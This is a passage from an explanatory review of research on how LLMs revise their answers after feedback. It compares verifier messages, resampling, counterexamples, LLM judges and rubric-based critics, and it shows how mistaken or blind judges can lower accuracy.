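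| Location | The fault is in the last word. |
| Evidence | The last word is "#BookSale". |
| Remedy | Delete "#BookSale". |

Most experiments add several of these parts at once, so it's hard to tell which one helped. Researchers also tend to use puzzles, games and code, where a program can check the answers, so their results may not carry over to rules such as "friendly in tone".

### Better information or more attempts?

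Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld: plan the moves that rearrange some blocks into a target layout.
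- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of planning problem with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

In most conditions, a program that was always right checked GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback was a bare rejection, the first error (for example, that points 1 and 3 are linked and both red) or every error. In another condition, GPT-4 checked its own answers. The researchers also tried resampling, in which GPT-4 was given only the original question each time, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

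| Percent solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

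GPT-4 was a poor checker of its own work. In a separate test on graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. A loop that uses such a checker discards correct answers until it runs out of rounds.

In Blocksworld, naming the first error rather than only saying "wrong" raised the share of problems solved from 60 to 87 percent. Even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72 percent there. In the other three columns, the gaps are small enough to be chance, which fits Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of detail in the feedback made very little difference.

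The resampling rows matter because a model with 15 tries and a correct checker needs only one right answer, so it will solve more problems whatever the feedback. On graph colouring, 15 fresh attempts did as well as 15 rounds of feedback and used fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. If a study compares a repair loop with a single answer, the measured benefit of feedback will include gains that extra attempts alone could have produced.

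Extra attempts have limits too. If GPT-4 had a 16 percent chance of solving every graph, 15 independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or about 93 percent of them. The 15 attempts actually solved 40 percent, and ten more added only 4 points. There must be graphs that GPT-4 almost never gets right, and to help on those, an explanation would have to do more than give it another try. Extra attempts are also of little use without a checker to pick out a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues took GPT-4's most common answer out of 15, with no checker, the results stayed within 2 points of a single attempt on all four kinds of problem.

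### How much comes from pass or fail alone?

Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, tried to measure what each layer of detail adds. Their models had to write out a network that met a list of conditions, for example that it be connected and have 15 nodes and 22 edges. A program checked the conditions, and the researchers scored the results from 0 to 1. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini with up to three rounds of revision:

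| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| New attempts, no checker | 0.749 |
| Pass or fail | 0.795 |
| Kind of condition broken | 0.802 |
| Each broken condition, with expected and actual values | 0.810 |

Pass-or-fail feedback alone accounts for 75 percent of the total gain. Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain depends mainly on the richness of the feedback rather than the number of rounds.

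Their own figures don't support this. Going from pass or fail to full detail raised the score by 0.015. With full detail, going from one round to five raised it by 0.021, so the number of rounds mattered at least as much. Both gains are close to the noise, since the score was 0.818 with a limit of 10 rounds, 0.827 with 15 and 0.816 with 20. The best evidence that detail helps at all is that the four kinds of feedback ranked in the same order at all six levels of the benchmark.

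The 75 percent also overstates how much the message "wrong" helps. In the loops with a checker, the software kept a revision only if it met a larger share of the conditions than the best draft so far. Without a checker, the software returned the last attempt. Part of the gain therefore comes from choosing the best draft, which requires no message to the model. That choice also used the share of conditions met, which is more information than pass or fail.

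A fairer baseline would use the checker to select from fresh attempts, as Stechly and colleagues did. Dubey compared a repair loop for agents with a similar baseline, and naming the failed check still fixed far more runs than retrying without feedback.

### Pointing to the fault or listing valid choices

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) came closer to testing the parts of an explanation separately. Two small open models played 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps to reach. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, which a program ran from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model could revise it, for up to four attempts in total.

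In one game, the plan was "go east", "open chest", "take spork". The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The program counts from 0, so it recorded this as command 1. The researchers compared four messages, each paired with the rejected plan.

| Message | In this game | Games won, Qwen 14B | Games won, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare error | Command 1 is not admissible | 14 | 8 |
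| Location and evidence | Command 1 was "open chest" | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 12 commands, including "take spork from type 4 chest" | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus valid commands, in labelled fields | As above | 36 | 29 |

Given the game's list of valid commands, the model changed its plan to "go east", "examine type 4 chest", "take spork from type 4 chest", and won. Examining the chest probably achieved nothing. The useful change was in the third command, which now used the chest's name from the list. An error message about "open chest" would not have supplied that name.

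Nearly all the improvement came from the list. Presenting it in labelled fields instead of prose saved a few attempts but led to almost no extra wins.

This result counts less against giving the location and evidence than it seems to. The bare error already gave the number of the bad command, which the model could look up in the rejected plan, so the second message mostly repeated what the model had. The list of commands gave an unusual amount of help, because with a two-step goal and at most 12 commands to choose from, copying the right line can nearly finish the job. A program also can't list every acceptable post about a book sale the way it can list the legal moves in a game.

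More attempts helped Qwen little without the list of valid commands. On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal varied the limit from two attempts to eight. Qwen won 4 or 5 games at every limit when it received bare errors, but its wins rose from 8 to 12 when the feedback gave valid commands in labelled fields. The models always chose their most likely next word in these runs, which makes it easy to repeat a mistake, but the gap was about as large when the researchers let Qwen's choices vary.

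Telling a model where the error is can help much more when the text to be corrected is long. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) studied small models that revise their own written instructions after a failure. In one experiment, the instructions had seven parts, and the arithmetic part contained a planted bad rule to round results to the nearest ten. The model saw a failed question from a different category, which gave no hint of the rounding problem. Its revisions fixed 65 percent of the errors that the bad rule caused on new questions when it could edit only the arithmetic part, compared with 8 percent when it could rewrite all the instructions.

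This restricted what the model could edit rather than giving it a message, and it required someone to know where the fault was. A second model, Phi-4-mini, broke slightly more correct answers when it edited one part than when it rewrote the whole text.

### Showing the model a case it got wrong

Evidence of an error can help a lot even when the feedback doesn't suggest a fix. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to turn 30 English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. A program tested each pattern on 24 strings. In the main condition, the program then showed the model up to two strings that the pattern wrongly accepted and up to two that it wrongly rejected.

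| Feedback, up to four attempts | Tasks solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 5 |
| Number of errors | 7 |
| General request to correct the pattern | 8 |
| Examples of wrongly handled strings | 27 |

The researchers note that runs with examples didn't use more attempts on average than runs with weaker kinds of feedback. That comparison offers little reassurance, because a loop that rarely succeeds should use nearly all its attempts. The reported averages imply that unsolved tasks in the error-count condition got about 3.3 attempts instead of four, so some runs must have stopped early. Early stopping can't explain the gap, though, because runs with examples had already solved 24 tasks by the third attempt.

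The examples may have helped so much because the descriptions were vague. One specified a letter "seven or more times". The model's pattern allowed other characters before and after the letters, while the corrected one allowed only letters. The description fits both patterns, and an error count wouldn't show which was intended. Listing "abcdefg!" as wrongly accepted would show that only letters are allowed. In such cases, the feedback adds information missing from the task description as well as correcting the answer.

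The strings in the feedback also came from the same 24 that decided whether a task was solved, so the model saw some of the strings it was tested on. With up to seven attempts, it solved all 30 tasks. To check for this problem, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for new strings on which each pattern gave the wrong result and allowed up to two further repairs. After that, 23 of the 30 patterns had no known errors. The researchers didn't run the same search for the weaker kinds of feedback, but the model had solved at most 8 tasks with those to begin with.

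Rong He tested a different kind of evidence: a failed question, the model's response and the correct answer. Qwen3-4B's revised instructions fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when the model had seen that failure than when it had seen another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Failures with a common cause are an exception. An agent that wrote programs to query a shop's database did as well when it saw another failure from the same family of questions as when it saw the failure itself, because the same bug often caused both.

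A model can also have all the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Another planted rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the expected answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions that followed such failures removed the rule's effect. In six of them, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when it had followed it, and two revisions made the rule stricter. With the rounding rule, the model identified the cause correctly in five of six cases. Naming the broken rule could have helped with the counts, since "five" against "5" fits more than one explanation, but nobody tested that.

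Fixing the failure a model was shown doesn't guarantee a better overall score. When Qwen3-4B revised a set of instructions with no planted faults, it fixed the failure it had seen 52 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for its other failures. But its total score fell by an average of 19 percentage points, often because the revision changed the line that controlled the length and format of answers. More lenient scoring roughly halved the loss.

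Evidence can also get lost before it reaches the model that makes the correction. An analysis by He of public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, covered 145 changes, each prompted by one randomly chosen failure. The changes fixed that failure 8.3 percent of the time and the agent's other failures 11.6 percent of the time, so the feedback had no detectable effect specific to the failure that prompted it. In this system, one model reads the failure and writes a general proposal, and the agent that edits the code sees only the proposal. The library would have a similar problem if its checker found "#BookSale" and someone passed this on as "follow the house style more closely".

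### When an explanation changes little

How much an explanation helps depends on whether the model can use it, as the two versions of Blocksworld show. The checking program gave GPT-4 the same kind of correct explanation in both. In the ordinary version, GPT-4 solved 27 more problems out of 100 with these explanations than with bare rejection. In the disguised version, where an explanation might be that the action "succumb" requires the condition "pain", it solved two fewer.

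In the Game of 24, the explanation gave the value of the failed expression, such as 12. This shows that the expression is wrong, as a bare rejection does, but gives little help in finding one that works. The explanation raised the share of problems solved by only 2 percentage points.

Other explanations are useful but cover too few of the faults. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, Su and Su (2026) used a program to recalculate the equations in answers to school maths questions and send back any false ones with the correct values. Some false equations are harmless because the answer quotes them or has already corrected them. In a "scoped" version, a second model tried to pick out the equations that the answer relied on, and the program reported errors only in those. Qwen2.5-7B reviewed 200 of its own answers, 124 of which were initially correct,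 once under each condition.

| What the model received | Correct after review | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general request to review | 125 | 2 | 1 |
| All false equations | 126 | 5 | 3 |
| Scoped equations only | 125 | 1 | 0 |

In three further groups of 100 questions, with two other models and a harder set of problems, the two kinds of equation feedback differed by at most one correct answer. Su and Su varied which equations the program reported to the model, not how fully it explained each one, so the comparison with the general request is more relevant here. It shows a difference of one answer in 200. One reason for the small difference is that only 31 of the 76 wrong answers triggered any alert, even when the program sent every false equation it found. In many wrong answers, the model sets up the problem badly and then calculates correctly.

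Feedback also can't correct errors that the checker doesn't test for. One level of the *GraphInstruct* benchmark asks for networks typical of a particular field, such as social networks. Scores on that level stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 regardless of the number of rounds or the detail of the feedback. The models already met about 90 percent of the conditions that the checker could test. They lost most of their points because the text of their networks was not much like the reference examples. Putting three examples in the prompt helped more than any amount of feedback, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.744 to 0.798.

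Ray and Goyal ran into the same limit with 15 programming tasks. Qwen's first program for each task passed the one visible test, so the loop never sent any feedback, even though hidden tests exposed a bug in one program.

### Starting again or editing the old answer

The effect of giving a reason may also depend on whether the model writes a new answer or edits the old one. In *VerifiAgent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) had GPT-4o check answers using a Python interpreter, a search engine and a logic solver. When GPT-4o rejected an answer, it either wrote a new one after seeing the feedback or edited the old one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

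| | MATH | ProverQA (logic) | StrategyQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| New answer, verdict only | 69.7 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| New answer, with reason | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| New answer, with reason and suggested fix | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Edit, verdict only | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Edit, with reason | 72.3 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Edit, with reason and suggested fix | 72.6 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

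When the model wrote a new answer, including the reason in the feedback improved accuracy clearly on maths and slightly elsewhere, and the suggested fix added little. When the model edited its answer, a reason helped slightly on maths but reduced accuracy on logic to below its level before the feedback. Han and colleagues conclude that writing a new answer consistently works better than editing, but their table shows this only when the feedback includes a reason. When the feedback gave only a verdict, editing worked better on all three datasets.

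The number of possible answers may explain part of this. StrategyQA questions have yes or no answers, so a correct verdict of "incorrect" already gives the solution, and a reason can only confirm it or confuse the model. Stechly and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because of a similar problem, as a model can solve a four-option question after three rejections just by not repeating an answer. On an open maths problem, "incorrect" rules out only one of countless possible answers, so a reason can add more information.

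The checker complicates the comparison in two ways. It is a language model and sometimes wrong, so a detailed reason can mislead the reviser. It also solves the problem itself before comparing results, so the reason it gives may contain the answer.

### What an explanation has to do

A small calculation compares the benefit of an explanation with that of extra attempts. Suppose a model can produce 20 equally likely revisions, two of which are right. After a bare rejection, its next attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, and at least one of its next three attempts succeeds 28 percent of the time if it doesn't repeat any. Now suppose an explanation rules out 15 of the wrong revisions. Those chances rise to 40 percent for one attempt and 90 percent for three.

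However, the explanation adds nothing if the model would never have tried the 15 revisions, or doesn't understand that they are ruled out. This fits most of the results above. Listing the valid commands ruled out nearly all the wrong choices, and showing a wrongly accepted string ruled out every pattern that accepted it. Giving the value of a failed sum ruled out hardly any expressions that GPT-4 was likely to try next. The disguised errors in Mystery Blocksworld ruled out many plans, but GPT-4 couldn't recognise those plans as faulty.

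None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming the rule. The closest test is in *GraphInstruct*, where feedback that gave only the kind of condition broken added 0.008 to the score. A name should help most when there are many rules and the fault is easy to spot once the rule is named. For example, "The post breaks the hashtag rule" is probably enough for any current model to find and delete "#BookSale". Quoting an unfriendly sentence would probably help more than saying "The post breaks the friendliness rule", which doesn't identify the sentence. Giving the location should help when the text is long, and suggesting a remedy should help when the model lacks information about the valid options.

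The two largest gains from detail, in the text games and the regular expressions, come from studies that gave every kind of multi-round feedback the same limit on attempts but didn't test resampling. We can still estimate the most that fresh attempts would have achieved. If a model solves a share p of the tasks at the first attempt, four independent attempts solve at most 1 − (1 − p)⁴ of them on average. The actual share would be lower because real tasks always vary in difficulty.

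| | Solved at first attempt | Four fresh attempts, at most | Four attempts with the best feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games, Qwen 14B | 9 of 50 | 27 | 36 |
| Text games, Llama 8B | 7 of 50 | 23 | 29 |
| Regular expressions, Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 30 | 16 | 27 |

The middle column is an estimate from small samples, and it generously assumes that fresh attempts would be as good as the first. Feedback still beat this estimate in all three cases. On graph colouring, however, where GPT-4 could make little use of the explanations, fresh attempts did just as well as feedback.

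## What happens when the feedback is mistaken?

Suppose the library's post gives the date correctly, but a judge reports that the date is missing. The model may then add a second date or rewrite the sentence, which could break a rule in a post that had obeyed them all. Overlooking a broken rule does less damage in a repair loop because it leaves the faulty post as it was. The experiments on naming broken rules measured the benefit of correct feedback, but they mostly used a program that was always right, so they don't show how much harm mistaken feedback does.

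### Rules fixed and rules broken

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this harm by counting the rules that each revision fixed and the rules it broke. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses to prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose rules a program can check. The responses met about 84 percent of the 1,664 rules that applied to them. Each model then revised its own responses, and the program checked every rule again. The researchers didn't use an LLM judge for this check because it might share the mistakes of the judge that gave the feedback and so count harmful edits as improvements.

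They compared five kinds of feedback:

- A blind judge read the response without the instruction and described any faults it found.
- An informed judge read the instruction too and described faults in free text.
- The informed judge gave only the names of the rules it thought the response had broken.
- The program gave an exact list of the broken rules.
- As a control, the model received no report, only a request to revise.

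Gemini 2.5 Flash played the judge each time. If a report named no faults, the response stayed as it was.

| Feedback | Rules fixed | Rules broken | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 90 | 331 | −0.145 |
| Informed judge, rule names | 93 | 78 | +0.009 |
| Request to revise only | 98 | 56 | +0.025 |
| Informed judge, free text | 128 | 64 | +0.038 |
| Exact list from the program | 111 | 13 | +0.059 |

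The last column is the number of rules fixed minus the number broken, divided by 1,664. The blind judge's change is (90 − 331) / 1,664, or −0.145, and the control's is (98 − 56) / 1,664, or +0.025. The paper gives this change for all five but the number fixed for only some, so the other counts here are calculated from the formula. The blind judge's reports lowered the pass rate from 84 to 70 percent, while the control, which only asked the model to revise, raised it to 87 percent.

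The five kinds of feedback differed much more in how many rules they broke than in how many they fixed. The exact list fixed fewer rules than the informed judge's free text, but did better overall because it broke only 13.

The models broke 331 rules after getting feedback from the blind judge. The judge had wrongly reported that 185 of these were already broken. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. This can also happen when the feedback is correct, and the models broke 13 rules this way when given the exact list.

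A judge that can't read the user's instruction has an almost impossible job, since nothing in a response shows, for example, that the user had banned commas. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test on 300 of the responses, in which the judge read the user's request without its rules about format, length and wording, as if a developer had put them in separate standing instructions. Revising the responses based on the judge's reports corrected 28 rule violations but introduced 66, which lowered the pass rate by 0.080. Two repeats gave nearly the same result. A developer could easily leave standing instructions out of the judge's prompt, because standard judging templates have no place for them.

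### Repeating the loop

The blind judge's feedback lowered the pass rate further with each round of revision. On the same 300 responses, the rate started at 85.1 percent and fell to 73.1, 70.6 and then 68.3 percent over three rounds. With the informed judge's free text, it rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points, to about 92.6 percent. With the exact list, it levelled off at 93.1 percent.

The control did better than the informed judge in the first round, gaining 5.9 points, but ended the third round at 89.9 percent, slightly below its score after the first. The model seems to catch some oversights when it rereads the instruction, but further rewriting mostly breaks outputs that were already correct.

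Acting on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge a random 63 percent of the rules helped far more. Its reports then raised the pass rate by 4.2 points, almost as much as when it saw all the rules. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Why naming the rules was not enough

The researchers also compared report formats on these 300 responses. The judge read the full instruction in every case.

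| Report | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Exact list of broken rules, from the program | +0.074 |
| Free text, from the judge | +0.059 |
| No report, only a request to revise | +0.059 |
| Score from 1 to 5, from the judge | +0.036 |
| Names of broken rules, from the judge | +0.013 |

The best and worst reports both list the names of broken rules, but they differ in accuracy, so naming the rule is not enough to make feedback useful. When the judge named rules, it wrongly reported as broken about 60 percent of the rules the output had satisfied. A model that trusts such a list will spend much of its effort changing things that were right. A score alone was less harmful than the judge's list but did slightly worse than no report at all.

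Accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. In free text, the judge raised false alarms on about 52 percent of satisfied rules (estimated by software that matched complaints to rules by keyword). That isn't much better than 60 percent, yet the results were clearly better. Free text may let the model see why the judge complained and notice when the complaint is wrong, while a bare rule name gives it nothing to check, but nobody tested this. The two formats also combined the judge's three votes differently, since any single complaint counted in free text but rule names needed a majority.

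Small differences between these figures mean little, since the informed judge's free text gained 5.9 points in this run and 4.8 in the three-round run. Making the judge somewhat more careful didn't measurably help either. When the researchers asked it whether the response met every rule, rather than whether it was good, its false-alarm rate fell from 55 to 41 percent. The pass rate rose by 5.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the vaguer question, but that difference is within the noise.

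### Answers to questions and maths problems

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B revising its own answers to 300 items from each of two other datasets, HaluEval (questions with supporting source texts) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The blind judge saw the HaluEval question but not the source, and the GSM8K solution but not the problem. The researchers scored the revisions against an answer key, using a small model on HaluEval to recognise different wordings of the same answer. They also tried a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

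| Feedback | HaluEval (77% right before) | GSM8K (88% right before) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to revise only | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Blind Gemini judge | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Blind Claude judge | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Informed Gemini judge | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed Claude judge | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| "Wrong", from the answer key | +4.7 | +3.0 |

Both blind judges lowered accuracy on both datasets, although the losses on GSM8K are within the noise. The informed Gemini judge made no clear difference on either. The informed Claude judge improved accuracy on both and raised the IFEval pass rate by 7.1 points. Two further runs on each of the three datasets all showed gains. A judge therefore needs the relevant material to produce useful reports, but having it doesn't guarantee them.

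Feedback from the Claude judge even worked better than feedback from the answer key, which showed only that an answer was wrong. Claude's reports could also describe the error and, on HaluEval, include facts from the source. Detailed feedback seems to help a good deal when the judge is accurate enough.

The request to revise, which had helped on IFEval, was the most harmful feedback on GSM8K. It turned 69 of the 265 correct solutions wrong and fixed about 11 of the 35 wrong ones. The researchers suggest that a model can check whether it obeyed a rule by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a sum. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and a model can also redo a sum.

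Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who work at the company Hosho, recorded their predictions before each planned experiment, but in a repository that outsiders can't yet inspect. Across the whole paper, 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set. They had predicted a different ranking of the feedback on IFEval and noticed the link with accuracy only after that prediction failed. They then predicted the link for HaluEval and GSM8K, and it held. But each test ranked only three kinds of feedback, so a random guess would get the order right one time in six, and one of the three kinds was correct by design.

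The harm from blind judges is better supported, since it appeared with two judges and in repeated runs. However, the revising models were small, and a stronger model might ignore more of a judge's mistakes.

### Why good answers have more to lose

On GSM8K, the informed Gemini judge's reports lowered accuracy, even though they led the model to repair about two thirds of the wrong solutions (23 of 35) and break only about a ninth of the correct ones (29 of 265). Accuracy fell because there were far more correct solutions than wrong ones to begin with.

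Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this. Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

Revision has no net effect on accuracy when a = R / (R + H). It helps when a is lower and does harm when a is higher. Two results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K show how much initial accuracy matters. In both, the model revised its answers without being told whether they were right.

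| Study | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 88% | about 31% | 26% | −19.3 |

The model repaired and broke answers at fairly similar rates in the two studies, yet revision appears to help a lot in one and hurt a lot in the other. At Zhang's rates, revision breaks even when about 65 percent of the first answers are correct. Only 17 percent were correct in Zhang's study, far below the model's initial accuracy in the other study, so something in Zhang's set-up, such as the prompt or a length limit, probably made the first answers worse. Part of the large gain may just be recovery from a bad first attempt.

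The formula also applies to individual rules. In the IFEval experiment, the initial outputs met 84 percent of the rules, and the request to revise fixed about 37 percent of the broken ones. At those rates, revision increases the number of rules met only if it breaks fewer than about 7 percent of those already met. The control broke 4 percent of them, and the blind judge's feedback broke about 24 percent.

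### When a model can correct itself

Much early research found that models were poor at correcting their own answers without outside feedback. Two 2026 studies suggest that this now depends on the task, the model and the request.

Zhang had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. It also lowered accuracy for 9 of 26 models on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Some models improved a lot, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B, which went from 56 to 84 percent on Corr2Cause.

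The wording of the request mattered too. Zhang tested five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, ranging from keeping the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it to changing it at any sign of weakness. All five lowered average accuracy. The instructions that pushed hardest for a change turned more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including newer commercial ones. Gains were clearest on SAT problems, in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. The other columns show results on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult set of reasoning tasks. All figures are percentages.

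| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1 percent of all its answers from right to wrong. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 13.25 percent, which was more than a third of the answers it had originally gotten right. It also corrected almost as many wrong answers, so its overall accuracy hardly changed and doesn't show how many answers the revision affected.

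Stav and colleagues also had two LLMs rate how easy the answers in each BBEH task were to check. Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). In Codenames, a word game where more than one clue can be good, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse as a result.

The study doesn't show that checking caused the gains on SAT, because the second pass also gave the model more time to work on the problem. Still, the pattern fits the results on IFEval, where rereading the instruction was enough to catch some broken rules. A model asked to look again at the library's post could probably spot a stray hashtag, but asking whether the post is friendly enough may just produce a different post.

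A developer can also try to predict which answers to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this, using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81 to 72 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86 percent. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, selective revision lost the whole gain from revision. Zhang couldn't confirm that every classifier had been tested on fresh questions, so these figures are only suggestive. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

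### Weak critics that still helped

A judge doesn't need to be very accurate for its feedback to help. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*. They collected real requests that contained rules, including one for a Twitter post with no hashtags. All four models they tried on it added hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo ended its post with "#NoTagNeeded".

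The DeCRIM method splits a request into separate rules and has a critic model check the answer against each one. If the critic finds a broken rule, the original model revises its answer. The table shows the percentage of requests on which Mistral 7B, a small open model, met every rule.

| Critic | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral itself, working from its own list of rules | 75.2 | 60.1 |
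| Mistral trained as a critic, with a correct list | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Strong critic, with a correct list | 93.7 | 80.4 |

The paper reports gains over the first row of 7.3 and 8.0 percent from the trained critic, and 22.0 and 33.8 percent from the strong critic. In percentage points, the gains are 5.6 and 4.8 for the trained critic and 16.9 and 20.3 for the strong one.

The strong critic was a program on IFEval, but on the real requests it was GPT-4-Turbo, which also graded the final answers. Some of the rise to 93.7 percent may therefore come from Mistral's answers fitting GPT-4-Turbo's particular interpretation of the rules. The figures also use the number of rounds, up to ten, that scored best, which slightly overstates how well the method works.

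The trained critic was unreliable (its kappa with human raters was only 0.28), yet its feedback helped. One likely reason is that DeCRIM's critics sent back only about a quarter of the answers. In one of Kumar and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the informed judge prompted changes to 275 of 300 responses. However, the trained critic slightly lowered the score of another small model, Vicuna 7B, on the real requests.

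Ferraz and colleagues also used critics to choose among new answers instead of to guide edits. When Mistral was its own critic and had the correct list, editing raised its scores by 1.7 and 2.2 points, while choosing among new answers lowered them by 0.3 and 0.6. With the strong critic, the two methods worked about equally well.

### Poor scores, useful complaints

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found a much larger gap between editing and choosing. It tested models that write short programs to call software tools, for example to plan a trip. Many of the faulty programs run without an error message but give the wrong answer, so running them doesn't reveal the fault.

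The researchers, from the defence company Anduril, had a model write a rubric from the task and the tools' documentation. The same model then judged the program on each item, scored it from 1 to 10 and rewrote it using those judgments and suggested fixes. The loop stopped at a score of 10, after two rounds without a better score, or after five rounds in total. It kept the highest-scoring version.

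In one task, the model had to decode a message that someone had converted to hexadecimal and then encrypted by shifting its letters. Its first program undid the steps in the wrong order and printed nonsense. The judge marked the items about step order as failed, and the model's next program printed the right answer, "KMPP".

The table gives success rates on 48 tasks, averaged over ten trials or, in the last column, also over seven models.

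| Method | Gemma 4 26B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Revision after a free-form critique | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Best of five attempts, by rubric score | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Revision with the same general rubric for every task | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Revision with a rubric for each task | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The total scores given by Gemma, an open model from Google, were a poor guide to whether a program was right. Programs that it scored at around 6 out of 10 were right 60 percent of the time, but those at around 8 were never right. Choosing the best of five attempts by score therefore didn't improve success, whereas revising with the itemised failures raised it from 0.50 to 0.85. Feedback such as "The output should be a number, not text" is useful whether the total score is 5 or 7. The total is used mainly to decide when to stop revising, and Gemma's top score was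 fairly reliable for that, since 87 percent of the programs that reached it during revision were right.

The judge's scores explain only part of this gap. On the travel tasks, Gemma's single attempts almost never succeeded, so five attempts rarely included a correct program for even a perfect judge to choose.

These results seem to conflict with the IFEval experiment, where rule names from a judge helped little. But LeVine and colleagues' judge also gave reasons and suggested fixes, and the loop could return an earlier version if a revision scored worse. The first attempts were also weaker, so revisions had less correct work to break. Showing which of these differences mattered would take an experiment that varied them separately.

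The itemised approach also failed when the judge lacked information. In a test on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, agents wrote programs in stages, and each stage relied on variables from earlier stages. At first, the judge and the reviser couldn't see which variables existed. Revision caused about twice as many crashes as it fixed, and the agents did worse than they did without revision. Once the researchers supplied the variable names, revision raised the success rate.

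### When the rule itself is wrong

A judge can also correctly apply a mistaken rule. LeVine and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by damaging the tools' documentation, which was the basis for the rubric. In one version, they deleted the last part of each description. In another, they replaced the names of the tools' inputs with false ones such as "arg0".

| Documentation | One attempt | Revision with a rubric |
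|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.713 | 0.831 |
| Last quarter of each description missing | 0.377 | 0.592 |
| Last three quarters missing | 0.352 | 0.560 |
| Wrong input names | 0.600 | 0.421 |

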